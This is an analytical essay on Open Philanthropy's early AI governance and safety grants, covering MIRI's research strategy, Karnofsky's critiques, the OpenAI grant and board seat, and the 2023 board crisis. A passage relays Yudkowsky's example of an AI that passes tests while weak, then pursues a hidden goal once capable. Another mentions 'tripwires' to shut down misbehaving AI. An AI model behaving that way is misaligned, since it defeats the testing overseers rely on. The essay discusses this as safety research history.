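The first grant in the top band went to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In an April 2016 interview with Open Philanthropy, he had explained why he doubted "hard takeoff" scenarios, in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable. Two months later he received three years of funding to study the social consequences of a different scenario, in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software tools and no single company or country controls it. The work would ideally result in a book.

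Open Philanthropy did not necessarily think this scenario was the most likely way for AI to develop. Staff wanted more careful analysis of possible futures in general and hoped others would copy the method. They admired *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on a society of emulated human brains, though they disagreed with some of it. Their main worry was that advanced AI might prove so unlike other software that they would later think they should have known the scenario was a poor choice.

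The grant was stronger than its small size suggests, for two reasons. It probably funded research that would not have happened soon without it, since staff were fairly confident that nobody else would fund the project and believed that Hanson would otherwise work on something else. It also paid a critic of a view popular among the funder's advisers to develop an alternative, which was a sensible precaution given Karnofsky's worry about an echo chamber.

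In May 2016 Karnofsky and Toner also spoke to Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They discussed computer security, international governance and the AI research field. Open Philanthropy described the conversation as part of an early investigation into how it could support policy and strategy work on the long-term outcomes of AI. In November it gave the foundation a $199,000 grant, titled *Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts*, for preliminary policy work by Eckersley. The grant linked Open Philanthropy to an established group with its own reasons to care about technology policy, when most of the people it knew in the field worked at a few specialist institutes.

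AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of human-level AI, received the least. Good Ventures gave it $32,000 in December 2016 (*AI Impacts — General Support*), and in 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 over two years. Both grants funded work on strategic questions about the risks of advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy also funded work by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, on the risks that advanced technology posed for the American government. He had already drafted a manuscript on the subject. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, $260,000 so that he could revise and publish it, hold a workshop, and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The result was *Technology Roulette*, a report on managing the risk of losing control of advanced technology. In September 2018 another grant, of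 $400,352, paid for him to keep presenting these ideas to American officials and to take them to national security leaders abroad, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

Open Philanthropy funded Hanson to learn something, but it already agreed with much of Danzig's message and was paying to spread it. Staff thought that the national security community should spend more time on accidents and other unintended effects of technology, and that someone with Danzig's experience could persuade it to. This is plausible, since officials are more likely to listen to a former Secretary of the Navy than to a philanthropist. But the grant's value depends on whether the message was right, because Danzig's standing would have helped a mistaken message just as much.

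Open Philanthropy filed both Danzig grants under global catastrophic risks in general, and Danzig's manuscript covered biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as AI. Muehlhauser still placed both grants in his top band. If only a third of the Danzig money had gone to AI governance, the total for the seven small grants would fall from $3.6 million to about $3.2 million.

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 to the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington chartered by Congress, for two years of AI policy seminars. Open Philanthropy hoped the series would inform decisions in Washington and help "identify and empower influential experts", which it called a key component of its AI policy strategy. By June 2020 the Wilson Center was launching its sixth AI series, a six-week course for congressional staff. Topics included how neural networks work, who the main players in AI are, and what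 AI means for national security.

One participant said that the course had helped an office decide whether to sponsor AI bills. The funder wanted this sort of effect, but the comment comes from a press release for the course and does not show whether the office made better decisions. The Wilson Center also reports that more than 1,200 government staffers have attended its technology courses since 2016, but that figure includes courses on other subjects and starts two years before the grant.

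Good Ventures also expected the seminars to draw more attention to AI policy in Washington, which risked the premature regulation that had worried Karnofsky in 2016. A basic course on neural networks is a fairly safe way to attract attention because it may also improve the staff's understanding. But staff who become interested in AI may still write bills that the funder would not have wanted.

### Fellowships and training

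Several of the grants were meant to train researchers or policy experts. They began at different times and supported training for different kinds of work, so not all of them belong in a total for governance.

The earliest was at the UCLA School of Law in May 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, the law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years to do academic research on governance and policy for advanced AI, publish papers and hold workshops. The grant comes to about $256,000 for each year of a fellow's time, though it also paid for the research and meetings. It was the largest in the top band before Georgetown, but Open Philanthropy published only a paragraph about it, with no reservations or forecasts. Staff had given more detail on Hanson's grant, which was less than a fifth of the size, including their reasons,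 their main doubt and the questions they would ask later.

A year later, Open Philanthropy launched the AI Fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning. Staff chose seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. Their funding totaled about $1,245,000 over five years, or roughly $178,000 each. The fellows included Noam Brown, who had helped to create the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison, a founding member of the AlphaGo project. Others worked on robots that learn safely and on explaining what happens inside neural networks.

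Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* says the fellows had a "broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. They would also meet once or twice a year, in the hope of forming a community. Muehlhauser left the fellowship off his governance list, which makes sense because it trained technical researchers. He also left off the AI Scholarships of February 2018, for which Good Ventures provided $159,000.

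Oxford's Research Scholars Programme was broader, training generalists who might work on AI governance but might also choose biosecurity or wider questions about humanity's future. Its early funding came from the July 2018 award to FHI, in which an education and training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt was among the largest items. Its first separate grant came in May 2020, which puts it outside the figures for 2016 to 2019. That grant, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*, provided $1,586,224 to hire future scholars.

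Open Philanthropy's own Technology Policy Fellowship, for people who wanted to enter American technology policy, began only in 2021, though people sometimes associate it with the years 2016 to 2019. In those years, someone who wanted to move into AI policy had the UCLA posts, the Oxford programmes and, from 2019, CSET, which planned to train staff and students for policy roles.

80,000 Hours tried to influence people before they had chosen a career. It gave free advice, online and in person, to talented young people who wanted to do good through their work. Open Philanthropy's grants to it in 2017, 2018 and 2019 came to $6.4 million, nearly twice the total of the seven small governance grants. However, most of its advice had nothing to do with AI policy.

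Open Philanthropy based its $510,000 grant to 80,000 Hours in 2018 on a rule it had set the year before. The charity would receive the smallest of three amounts: $1.25 million, the amount it raised from other donors in 2017, or the amount needed to bring its bank balance to $3.75 million. This gave the charity a reason to find other supporters. Open Philanthropy reported that the amount from other donors was the smallest. The next grant, described in Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)*, was more than nine times as large, though it covered two years.

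### The case for funding people before projects

In 2020, after most of these grants, Muehlhauser gave the main reason for investing in people. He wrote for Open Philanthropy that it was hard to identify "intermediate goals" that would clearly make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. One of his responses was to find and support capable people who wanted transformative AI to benefit everyone.

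An example with invented numbers shows why this might help. Suppose a policy is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. A grant that gets the policy adopted today has an expected value of zero. Now suppose the funder instead trains someone who will decide later, when more is known, whether to push for the policy. If this person always judges correctly, the policy goes ahead only when it is good, and the expected value is 0.5 × 100 = 50 units. If the person judges correctly 60% of the time, the expected value is (0.5 × 0.6 × 100) − (0.5 × 0.4 × 100) = 10 units, and at 50% it is zero.

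Funding people's training is a bet that they will later know more than the funder does now. There was some reason to make this bet in 2016, when transformative AI seemed far enough away that researchers could still learn a lot. Trained people can also switch subjects as the situation changes. The field was short of people at the time, and there was no clear route into strategy work.

The argument applies most clearly to fellowships for people at the start of their careers. Most of the early governance grants instead backed established individuals. Muehlhauser's list names a scholar or expert beside six of the seven small grants in his top band, and only the Wilson Center's grant is for an institution alone. Dafoe's funding continued when he moved from Yale to Oxford. An established expert can start at once and has a record that the funder can inspect, but is less likely to change direction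 in response to new evidence. Such grants can also depend heavily on one person. Open Philanthropy staff wrote that they would need to reconsider their support for the Georgetown grant if CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, left.

The weakness of training newcomers is that it leaves the hard question of which policies would help for someone else to answer. If those trained spend their careers recruiting and training others, the field can grow for years without getting much closer to an answer. People chosen because they share a funder's outlook are also less likely to notice its mistakes.

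The results are also hard to measure. When Open Philanthropy (2017) investigated 80,000 Hours, the charity had counted about 1,500 significant changes of career plan since 2011, adjusted for their likely impact. It valued each unit of this count at about the same as one person's pledge to donate through Giving What We Can, and the average cost per unit was about £472. Beckstead, who investigated the grant, was fairly confident that at least half of the changes were meaningful and valuable. If the other half were worthless, the cost would be £944, which is still very little for a change of career.

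But 80,000 Hours may not have caused all the plan changes it counted. Some people would have changed their plans anyway, perhaps a little later. Staff found some of the charity's documents "salesy" and thought it understated how much other parts of the effective altruism movement had contributed. They also forecast a 66% chance that the charity would claim at least 1,500 impact-adjusted plan changes in 2017. That forecast was easy to score, but the charity could claim that many changes even if its advice made little difference.

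New researchers also need guidance from experienced people, and a small field has few of them. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy had the impression that junior researchers at FHI got little attention from a senior investigator and might choose better projects with more guidance. Bostrom produced much of the institute's most important work but supervised them relatively little. Funding Cotton-Barratt's training programme the next year was a reasonable response because it paid for teaching as well as salaries, though it could not quickly increase the number of people qualified to teach the subject.

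Training also takes time. An AI Fellow who used all five years of support would finish in 2023, seven years into the 20-year period of Karnofsky's forecast. The delay is modest if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s or later. If it had arrived within ten years of the forecast, as Karnofsky also considered possible, a fellow would have had about three years to use the training.

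## The case for funding a technical research group first

Training people did not settle what they should work on. MIRI held that the decisive work was mathematical, and that a small, careful group should do it before anyone built a general AI. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for years mainly wrote about the danger of AI and ran a conference. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research full time.

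Some of the institute's staff thought they might build general AI themselves. This would be an example of the small-group scenario, in which a small research team builds very powerful AI well ahead of everyone else. In interviews, staff told Karnofsky (2011) that they were laying the groundwork "for a project to build an FAI", or friendly AI, whose goals are good for humanity. They wanted it to exist before anyone built an unfriendly one. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and staff thought the project might cost several million a year once they had the right team.

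MIRI had scaled back this ambition somewhat by 2013, when it rewrote its bylaws so that it would build such a system only if necessary. That October, Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt met MIRI's leaders to argue about strategy, and Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Yudkowsky described the mission as "just go do it", because civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own. He added that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but expected the builders would need to care far more about safety than any existing AI project did.

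### Why mathematics might have to come first

Yudkowsky expected little warning, because he thought an AI able to rewrite its own code might suddenly become vastly more capable. He told the meeting that he would have been much more optimistic about how civilisation would cope if he had expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters.

He also thought that safety had to be part of the design from the start, since he knew of no way to take an arbitrary powerful system and make it safe afterwards. He gave the example of an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can only get smiles by making people happy, so it passes 10,000 tests and its programmers conclude that it wants people to be happy. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead.

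Greater intelligence would not correct a wrong goal. A system can discover that a belief is false when its predictions fail, but no observation would show it that its goal is wrong. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something close to mathematical proof for the part of an AI that controls how it rewrites itself. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survived 100 rewrites would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Testing might show that a single rewrite was fairly safe, but the system would need a guarantee covering all of them.

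If all this is right, a policy institute can do little, because officials cannot require a safe design that nobody knows how to specify. And if a few insights are enough to build general AI, one team might make the important choices before any government noticed. Only people who already understood the problem could act in time, and the mathematics might take decades, so a funder should pay for the mathematics first. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, added that some strategic questions could only be answered by trying to design such systems. For example, he wanted to know how many designs close to a friendly AI would be worse than the paperclip maximiser. On this view, even a funder who cares mainly about policy has a reason to begin with technical work.

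Yudkowsky had little hope of handing MIRI's results to an unrelated project 30 years later, because that project would have built its system the wrong way from the beginning. The value of the mathematics therefore depended heavily on who built the AI, which was awkward for a philanthropist. Karnofsky saw this and asked whether MIRI should be planning to build a friendly AI or producing research for anyone to use.

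Steinhardt disputed the premise that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical work was done on safety, the later builders could add it. Adding it early would take less technical work but much more effort persuading the people building AI. Amodei doubted that an AI with such a crude goal would work well enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that although a safe AI has to work, an AI can work without being safe.

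They also disagreed about whether ordinary researchers would take up the problem. Steinhardt pointed to programs that watched an expert drive and inferred what the driver was trying to achieve, and he expected commercial pressure to produce better ones. Yudkowsky considered the existing programs far too simple, and thought that in 30 years still nobody would be working on the general problem of giving an AI the right goals. That forecast was wrong, because within two years the Future of Life Institute was funding several academics to study how machines could learn human preferences.

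### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

GiveWell (2010) had already written in a blog post that it was a shame many people laughed off the risks of AI, but had judged the institute a weak giving opportunity. Karnofsky (2012) gave his reasons in May on the forum LessWrong. He made three objections to the institute's argument and then questioned whether its staff were the right people for the job.

He first supposed that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument for its friendliness. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%. The argument might use the wrong definition of safety, or the AI might have a flawed model of the world, and nobody would have tested the theory before everything depended on it.

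His second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the result and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and it has no goal that tricking a user who prefers another route would serve. Karnofsky thought that general AI would probably work this way too, because nearly all existing software did. A general tool could help people solve the friendliness problem, which would make the institute's early theory unnecessary.

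Commenters on the post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, found two weaknesses in this. One argued that people who followed a long and complicated plan without understanding it might do as much harm as an agent would. Another, a systems administrator, described routinely building programs that answer a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once they proved reliable. The second comment is still especially convincing because it explains why people might turn a safe tool into an agent without being forced to.

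Karnofsky's last objection was that the institute's scenario required too many things to go a particular way. He thought specialised AI might change the world so much before general AI arrived that the early theory would no longer apply. In a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and donor to the institute, he had compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before people used the internet. Tallinn wanted more research of this kind, such as "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly, though Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) agreed that the value of such research was hard to assess so early. By 2012, Karnofsky saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

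Karnofsky estimated at most a 10% chance that the theory matters, and at most a 10% chance that the institute's AI would turn out well if it did. Together, these estimates imply at most a 1% chance of success, before allowing for the possibility that someone else builds general AI first. Karnofsky did not multiply the figures himself, but he rejected the argument that a huge goal justifies a donation even at a tiny probability of success, and noted that the institute's leaders rejected it too.

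He doubted the institute's staff because he saw no major invention or commercial success from them, and no clear endorsement from people with relevant expertise. The institute's best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, seemed to him to disagree with its central claims. In 2011 he had suggested that it prove itself with harmless products such as translation software. Its staff were wary, since publishing knowledge useful for general AI might help someone build an unfriendly one. Their caution made sense given their theory, but it denied outsiders the easiest way to check the staff's ability.

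Muehlhauser read a draft and broadly conceded that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about the cause to put their money in a fund for later use, which he thought would probably help the institute's mission more than donating to the institute would.

### What he had withdrawn by 2016

Four years later, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky disclosed another reason for his early scepticism that he had left out of the critique. MIRI's staff had seemed to consider it "a live possibility" that they would build general AI themselves, with a substantial lead over any other group. He had taken this as a sign that they were unrealistic about their own abilities. The staff's remarks in 2011 confirm that they hoped to do this, though considering something possible is a weaker claim than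 expecting it.

He withdrew the objection about experts, since nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and the relevant people at MIRI. He also mostly gave up the argument about tools. He had met no AI researchers who made it, and because of reinforcement learning he now thought an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it hard to see how a program reached its answers, which weakened his hope that people could check a tool's reasoning. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. The coding agents that spread in 2025 suggest that he was right to change his view of tools.

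MIRI had also become better run and more focused. Karnofsky acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a minor part in changing his mind. He shared a house with Beckstead, who knew many more people in effective altruism and later investigated both of the early MIRI grants.

He had come to believe in the problem much more than in MIRI's solution, and he kept some of his other objections. He still thought that much of the movement gave too little weight to feedback loops, which involve trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. He did not retract his view that a theory of friendliness would probably fail on its first real use, or say that he now found the small-group scenario realistic.

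### The grants of 2016 and 2017

The first grant, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (August 2016), gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. Open Philanthropy had reviewed five recent results that MIRI considered among its best. Most concerned how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to prove. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics wrote reviews, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

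Staff likened the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, although one paper drew praise. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This was a serious problem for the grant, since Karnofsky had made AI a priority that May partly because he considered such a short timeline plausible.

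MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If so, the funder could learn very little from a bad review. MIRI (2016) accepted most of the criticism as reasonable. But it argued that two of the papers the reviewers had disliked led directly to a stronger result called logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

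Staff gave the money anyway, partly because they were unsure of their own assessment and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. They also valued having some researchers who looked for ways that standard approaches could fail, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. But they worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the subject, and that its staff had little experience of machine learning. They thought any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose the one that best signalled their attitude.

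Open Philanthropy made its next grant to MIRI in October 2017, sooner than planned. It awarded $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Staff explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. They had previously found nobody of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, including one to OpenAI eight times as large, so staff worried less that a big grant would look like an endorsement.

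One favourable review is weak evidence for more than doubling the annual funding, but it was evidence the staff had lacked in 2016, when logical induction was unpublished and no outsider had reviewed it. The review did less to resolve the doubt about relevance, and the staff said they remained sceptical on balance. They had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which is the kind of justification one would expect from a hits-based funder. They gave no sign of expecting MIRI to build general AI.

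A third grant, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), added $2,652,500 over two years. The three grants total $6.9 million, nearly twice as much as the seven small governance grants of the same period combined. Open Philanthropy therefore gave substantial support to the case for mathematics first, though it never fully accepted that case.

### From mathematics to advertising

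MIRI had begun to change course before the second grant. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff concluded that general AI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) explained that by the end of the year they were exploring new research directions alongside the old agenda. They had also moved away from the small-group scenario, at least for themselves. According to *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI" and hoped to help future developers choose designs that were easier to align.

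In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep most new results private, which again made its work harder for a funder to judge. At the end of 2020 its director, Nate Soares, reported limited progress on its new research directions and said that senior staff had become more pessimistic about them.

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, thinks the original plan was a mistake even judged without hindsight. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argues that a small team would face safety problems it could not even recognise. Dai is answering the defence that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case it proved easy. Dai's argument is close to Karnofsky's first objection, which Karnofsky had illustrated in 2012 with one of Dai's comments.

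In 2023 MIRI reversed its priorities, putting policy and public communication ahead of research. It sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders still believed that the technical problem was real and very hard, but they doubted that alignment research could succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) warns of an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

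Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to the public in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a bestseller, and a congressman held up a copy in Congress the following January (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with plans for cinema screenings and outdoor advertisements in New York. One LessWrong user, rcc (2026), welcomed the effort but doubted that the campaign's video would persuade newcomers, because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would kill anyone. Another user replied that plenty of people already knew the idea and distrusted AI companies.

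## The case for a place inside a leading laboratory: the OpenAI grant

By the end of 2017 MIRI no longer planned to build general AI itself and hoped to influence whoever did. Open Philanthropy had already sought such influence in March 2017, when it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. OpenAI's first co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, an investor who later became its chief executive. The grant was 60 times the size of Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI.

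OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and having Karnofsky join OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). He and one other director would oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. The grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares in OpenAI.

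Staff expected the money to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. The grant's value therefore depended mostly on what Karnofsky could do from the board.

### Why a laboratory

Staff wanted to get close to a group in industry that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field, and employed top researchers. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Vicarious, another company, might also have qualified, but it published too little for them to tell. DeepMind belonged to Google and had no obvious need for a grant. OpenAI was a nonprofit in the same city as Open Philanthropy, and people at the two organisations already knew each other.

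Staff thought leading AI laboratories would be essential for making safety research practical, especially if industry pulled ahead of universities. They also thought a leading laboratory that took the risks seriously would make the subject more respectable and give safety researchers somewhere to build a career. If transformative AI seemed close, the laboratory's views would help shape the policy debate.

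The size of the grant had more to do with timing. Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI was then "fairly likely" to have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Staff also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. A grant for one line of research is useful only if that research turns out to be relevant, whereas someone who knows a leading laboratory well can respond to whatever happens.

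Staff published no estimate of the odds, but they can be illustrated with Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and an invented 30% chance that OpenAI would be decisive if it came. On these numbers, the $30 million grant bought a 3% chance of having worked closely with the decisive organisation, which is like paying $1 billion for a certainty. That might be a fair price if the grant brought real influence over how the technology arrives, but it is a very bad one if it brought only the chance to give advice that the laboratory could ignore.

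The argument also has a gap, because the forecast covered 20 years and the grant lasted three. For Karnofsky's influence to matter if OpenAI became decisive in 2030, it would have to last in OpenAI's rules, staff or habits long after he had left. Open Philanthropy's staff said they were comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had other sources of money and would not depend on them. That independence protected Open Philanthropy from blame for OpenAI's actions, but it also meant OpenAI could do without its support.

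### Openness and personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed one past disagreement with OpenAI, over the idea it had launched with, that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Wide distribution could stop one company or government from dominating everyone else, but it could also give a dangerous system to anyone who would misuse it or run it carelessly. Staff thought either effect might matter more. OpenAI had since written that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though they would not be surprised by new ones.

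They saw these different starting assumptions as an advantage, because the two organisations could learn from each other. That makes sense for a discussion, but Open Philanthropy had only one vote on the board, so its director would be outvoted if they disagreed with the rest of the board about releasing a powerful system.

It also disclosed personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI, technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky's housemates. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Staff wrote that they had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part" on their technical advisers' views, so some of the advice favoring OpenAI may have come from two of its own employees. OpenAI staff also reviewed the write-up before Open Philanthropy published it.

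The advice about OpenAI's technical standing proved excellent. The personal ties to people at OpenAI are more troubling for the judgement that its leaders were "highly value-aligned" with Open Philanthropy. Outsiders could compare laboratories by their published research, but they had little way to check what Altman and his colleagues valued, and friends inside OpenAI were poorly placed to give a detached opinion.

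### What OpenAI received

Some observers thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, disagreed. He argued that if such a small share meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else in exchange for the seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement, and he called the deal "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

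Hoffman was thinking mainly of people who had not yet formed a view. A year later, someone deciding where to give or work would see OpenAI alongside MIRI and other groups that Open Philanthropy funded to make AI safer. If none of those other groups spoke out about OpenAI's problems, the newcomer would take their silence for a consensus.

Commenters on his post objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed a philanthropist's approval. One, writing as Aceso Under Glass, suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free because it valued his advice, but charged for it only to make it easier to turn other groups away. Another pointed out that a $1 billion pledge did not mean OpenAI already had the money.

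The last objection was right, and Hoffman was wrong to treat Open Philanthropy's money as a token sum. Open Philanthropy was one of OpenAI's major donors. Musk, the main early funder, gave $38 million in OpenAI's first years, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The Washington broadcaster WTOP found from tax filings that OpenAI's nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018, so a $10 million instalment would have covered about a fifth of that year's costs.

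Hoffman replied that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation he thought was increasing the risk. It could have paid for safety research somewhere else.

His point about endorsement also holds after the correction, because Open Philanthropy treated the size of a grant as a signal, as it had with MIRI in 2016. By that standard, the $30 million grant signaled strong approval, though nobody has measured how many people it persuaded.

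### Whether the grant sped up a race

Critics later argued that OpenAI's advances, and the excitement around them, pushed other companies to move faster and left less time to make AI safe. If they are right, Open Philanthropy helped pay for the problem it was trying to solve. Its write-up does not mention this possibility, although staff said they could not communicate all their thinking. Karnofsky had warned the year before that it would be easy to do harm in this field, so the omission is hard to excuse in a document about his largest AI grant.

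He responded to the criticism on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He called the question "highly debatable". He also thought the grant was separate from OpenAI's overall record, since much of its purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions.

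In a forum discussion, Moskovitz, who provided the money, put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have either run short of money sooner, and so created its for-profit company sooner, or received more from its other backers. He recalled that Altman had simply invited Open Philanthropy to join in and had not been bargaining for better terms. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had, if anything, slowed things down.

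One of his critics replied that AI research is like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winner. A laboratory with $100 million would then have a 63% chance of at least one winner (1 − 0.99^100), and one with $130 million would have a 73% chance. An extra $30 million could therefore have made a real difference, and a striking result would have attracted investors. There would be no gain if someone else would have supplied the $30 million anyway.

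Moskovitz is probably right that the grant money changed little, although he had an obvious interest in that conclusion. OpenAI raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, which suggests that funding was not hard to find, and investors were moving into AI quickly. Microsoft might have been less willing to invest, though, if OpenAI had done fewer experiments by then.

One admirer of the grant guessed that staff who had joined OpenAI out of concern for the long-term future had sped up AI by six months to three years, although most of them would have worked there without the grant. If Open Philanthropy's approval attracted even a small share of those staff, it could have contributed more to the race than the $30 million did. Hoffman's argument and the later one both lead to this concern, and neither Karnofsky nor Moskovitz answered it.

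### A nonprofit with a company inside it

In 2017, the year of the grant, OpenAI's founders considered creating a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority stake and appoint four of 12 directors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. They did not go ahead with the plan, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on what investors could earn, and took $1 billion from Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki. The nonprofit's board remained in charge. Karnofsky sat on that board, so within two years of making a grant to a charity, Open Philanthropy was helping to oversee a company with investors. The nonprofit itself now did very little, and its spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP.

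Karnofsky never had much formal power at OpenAI. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which relies heavily on tax filings and archived web pages, lists him as one of seven directors at the end of 2018 and one of eight a year later. He stayed on the board after the three-year grant ended in 2020.

Then a group of OpenAI's staff, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to start Anthropic, a rival laboratory that presented itself as more focused on safety. Karnofsky, who had by then married Daniela, resigned from OpenAI's board in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Anthropic had announced itself that May, so he appears to have been an OpenAI director for several months while his wife helped build its competitor.

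Helen Toner joined the board in September 2021. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as director of strategy at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and noted her earlier work at Open Philanthropy. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her to take over his seat. A commenter replied that the agreement had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have suggested Toner but had no right to appoint her. The commenter's reading seems better. Open Philanthropy had paid for a place on the board for a limited time, and whatever influence it had after 2021 came from the outlook it shared with some directors.

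### The board crisis of November 2023

The board shrank from nine members to six in early and mid-2023, as three directors left and nobody replaced them. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed the president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

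Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. Toner resigned at the end of the month.

Toner (2023) said the directors' decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and denied that they had wanted to slow OpenAI down. Many people had assumed that they acted out of fear of powerful AI. In her first extensive interview on the subject, in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). She said, for example, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

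Other insiders later supported parts of this account under oath, in Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). But a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that, although the directors had acted within their discretion, Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

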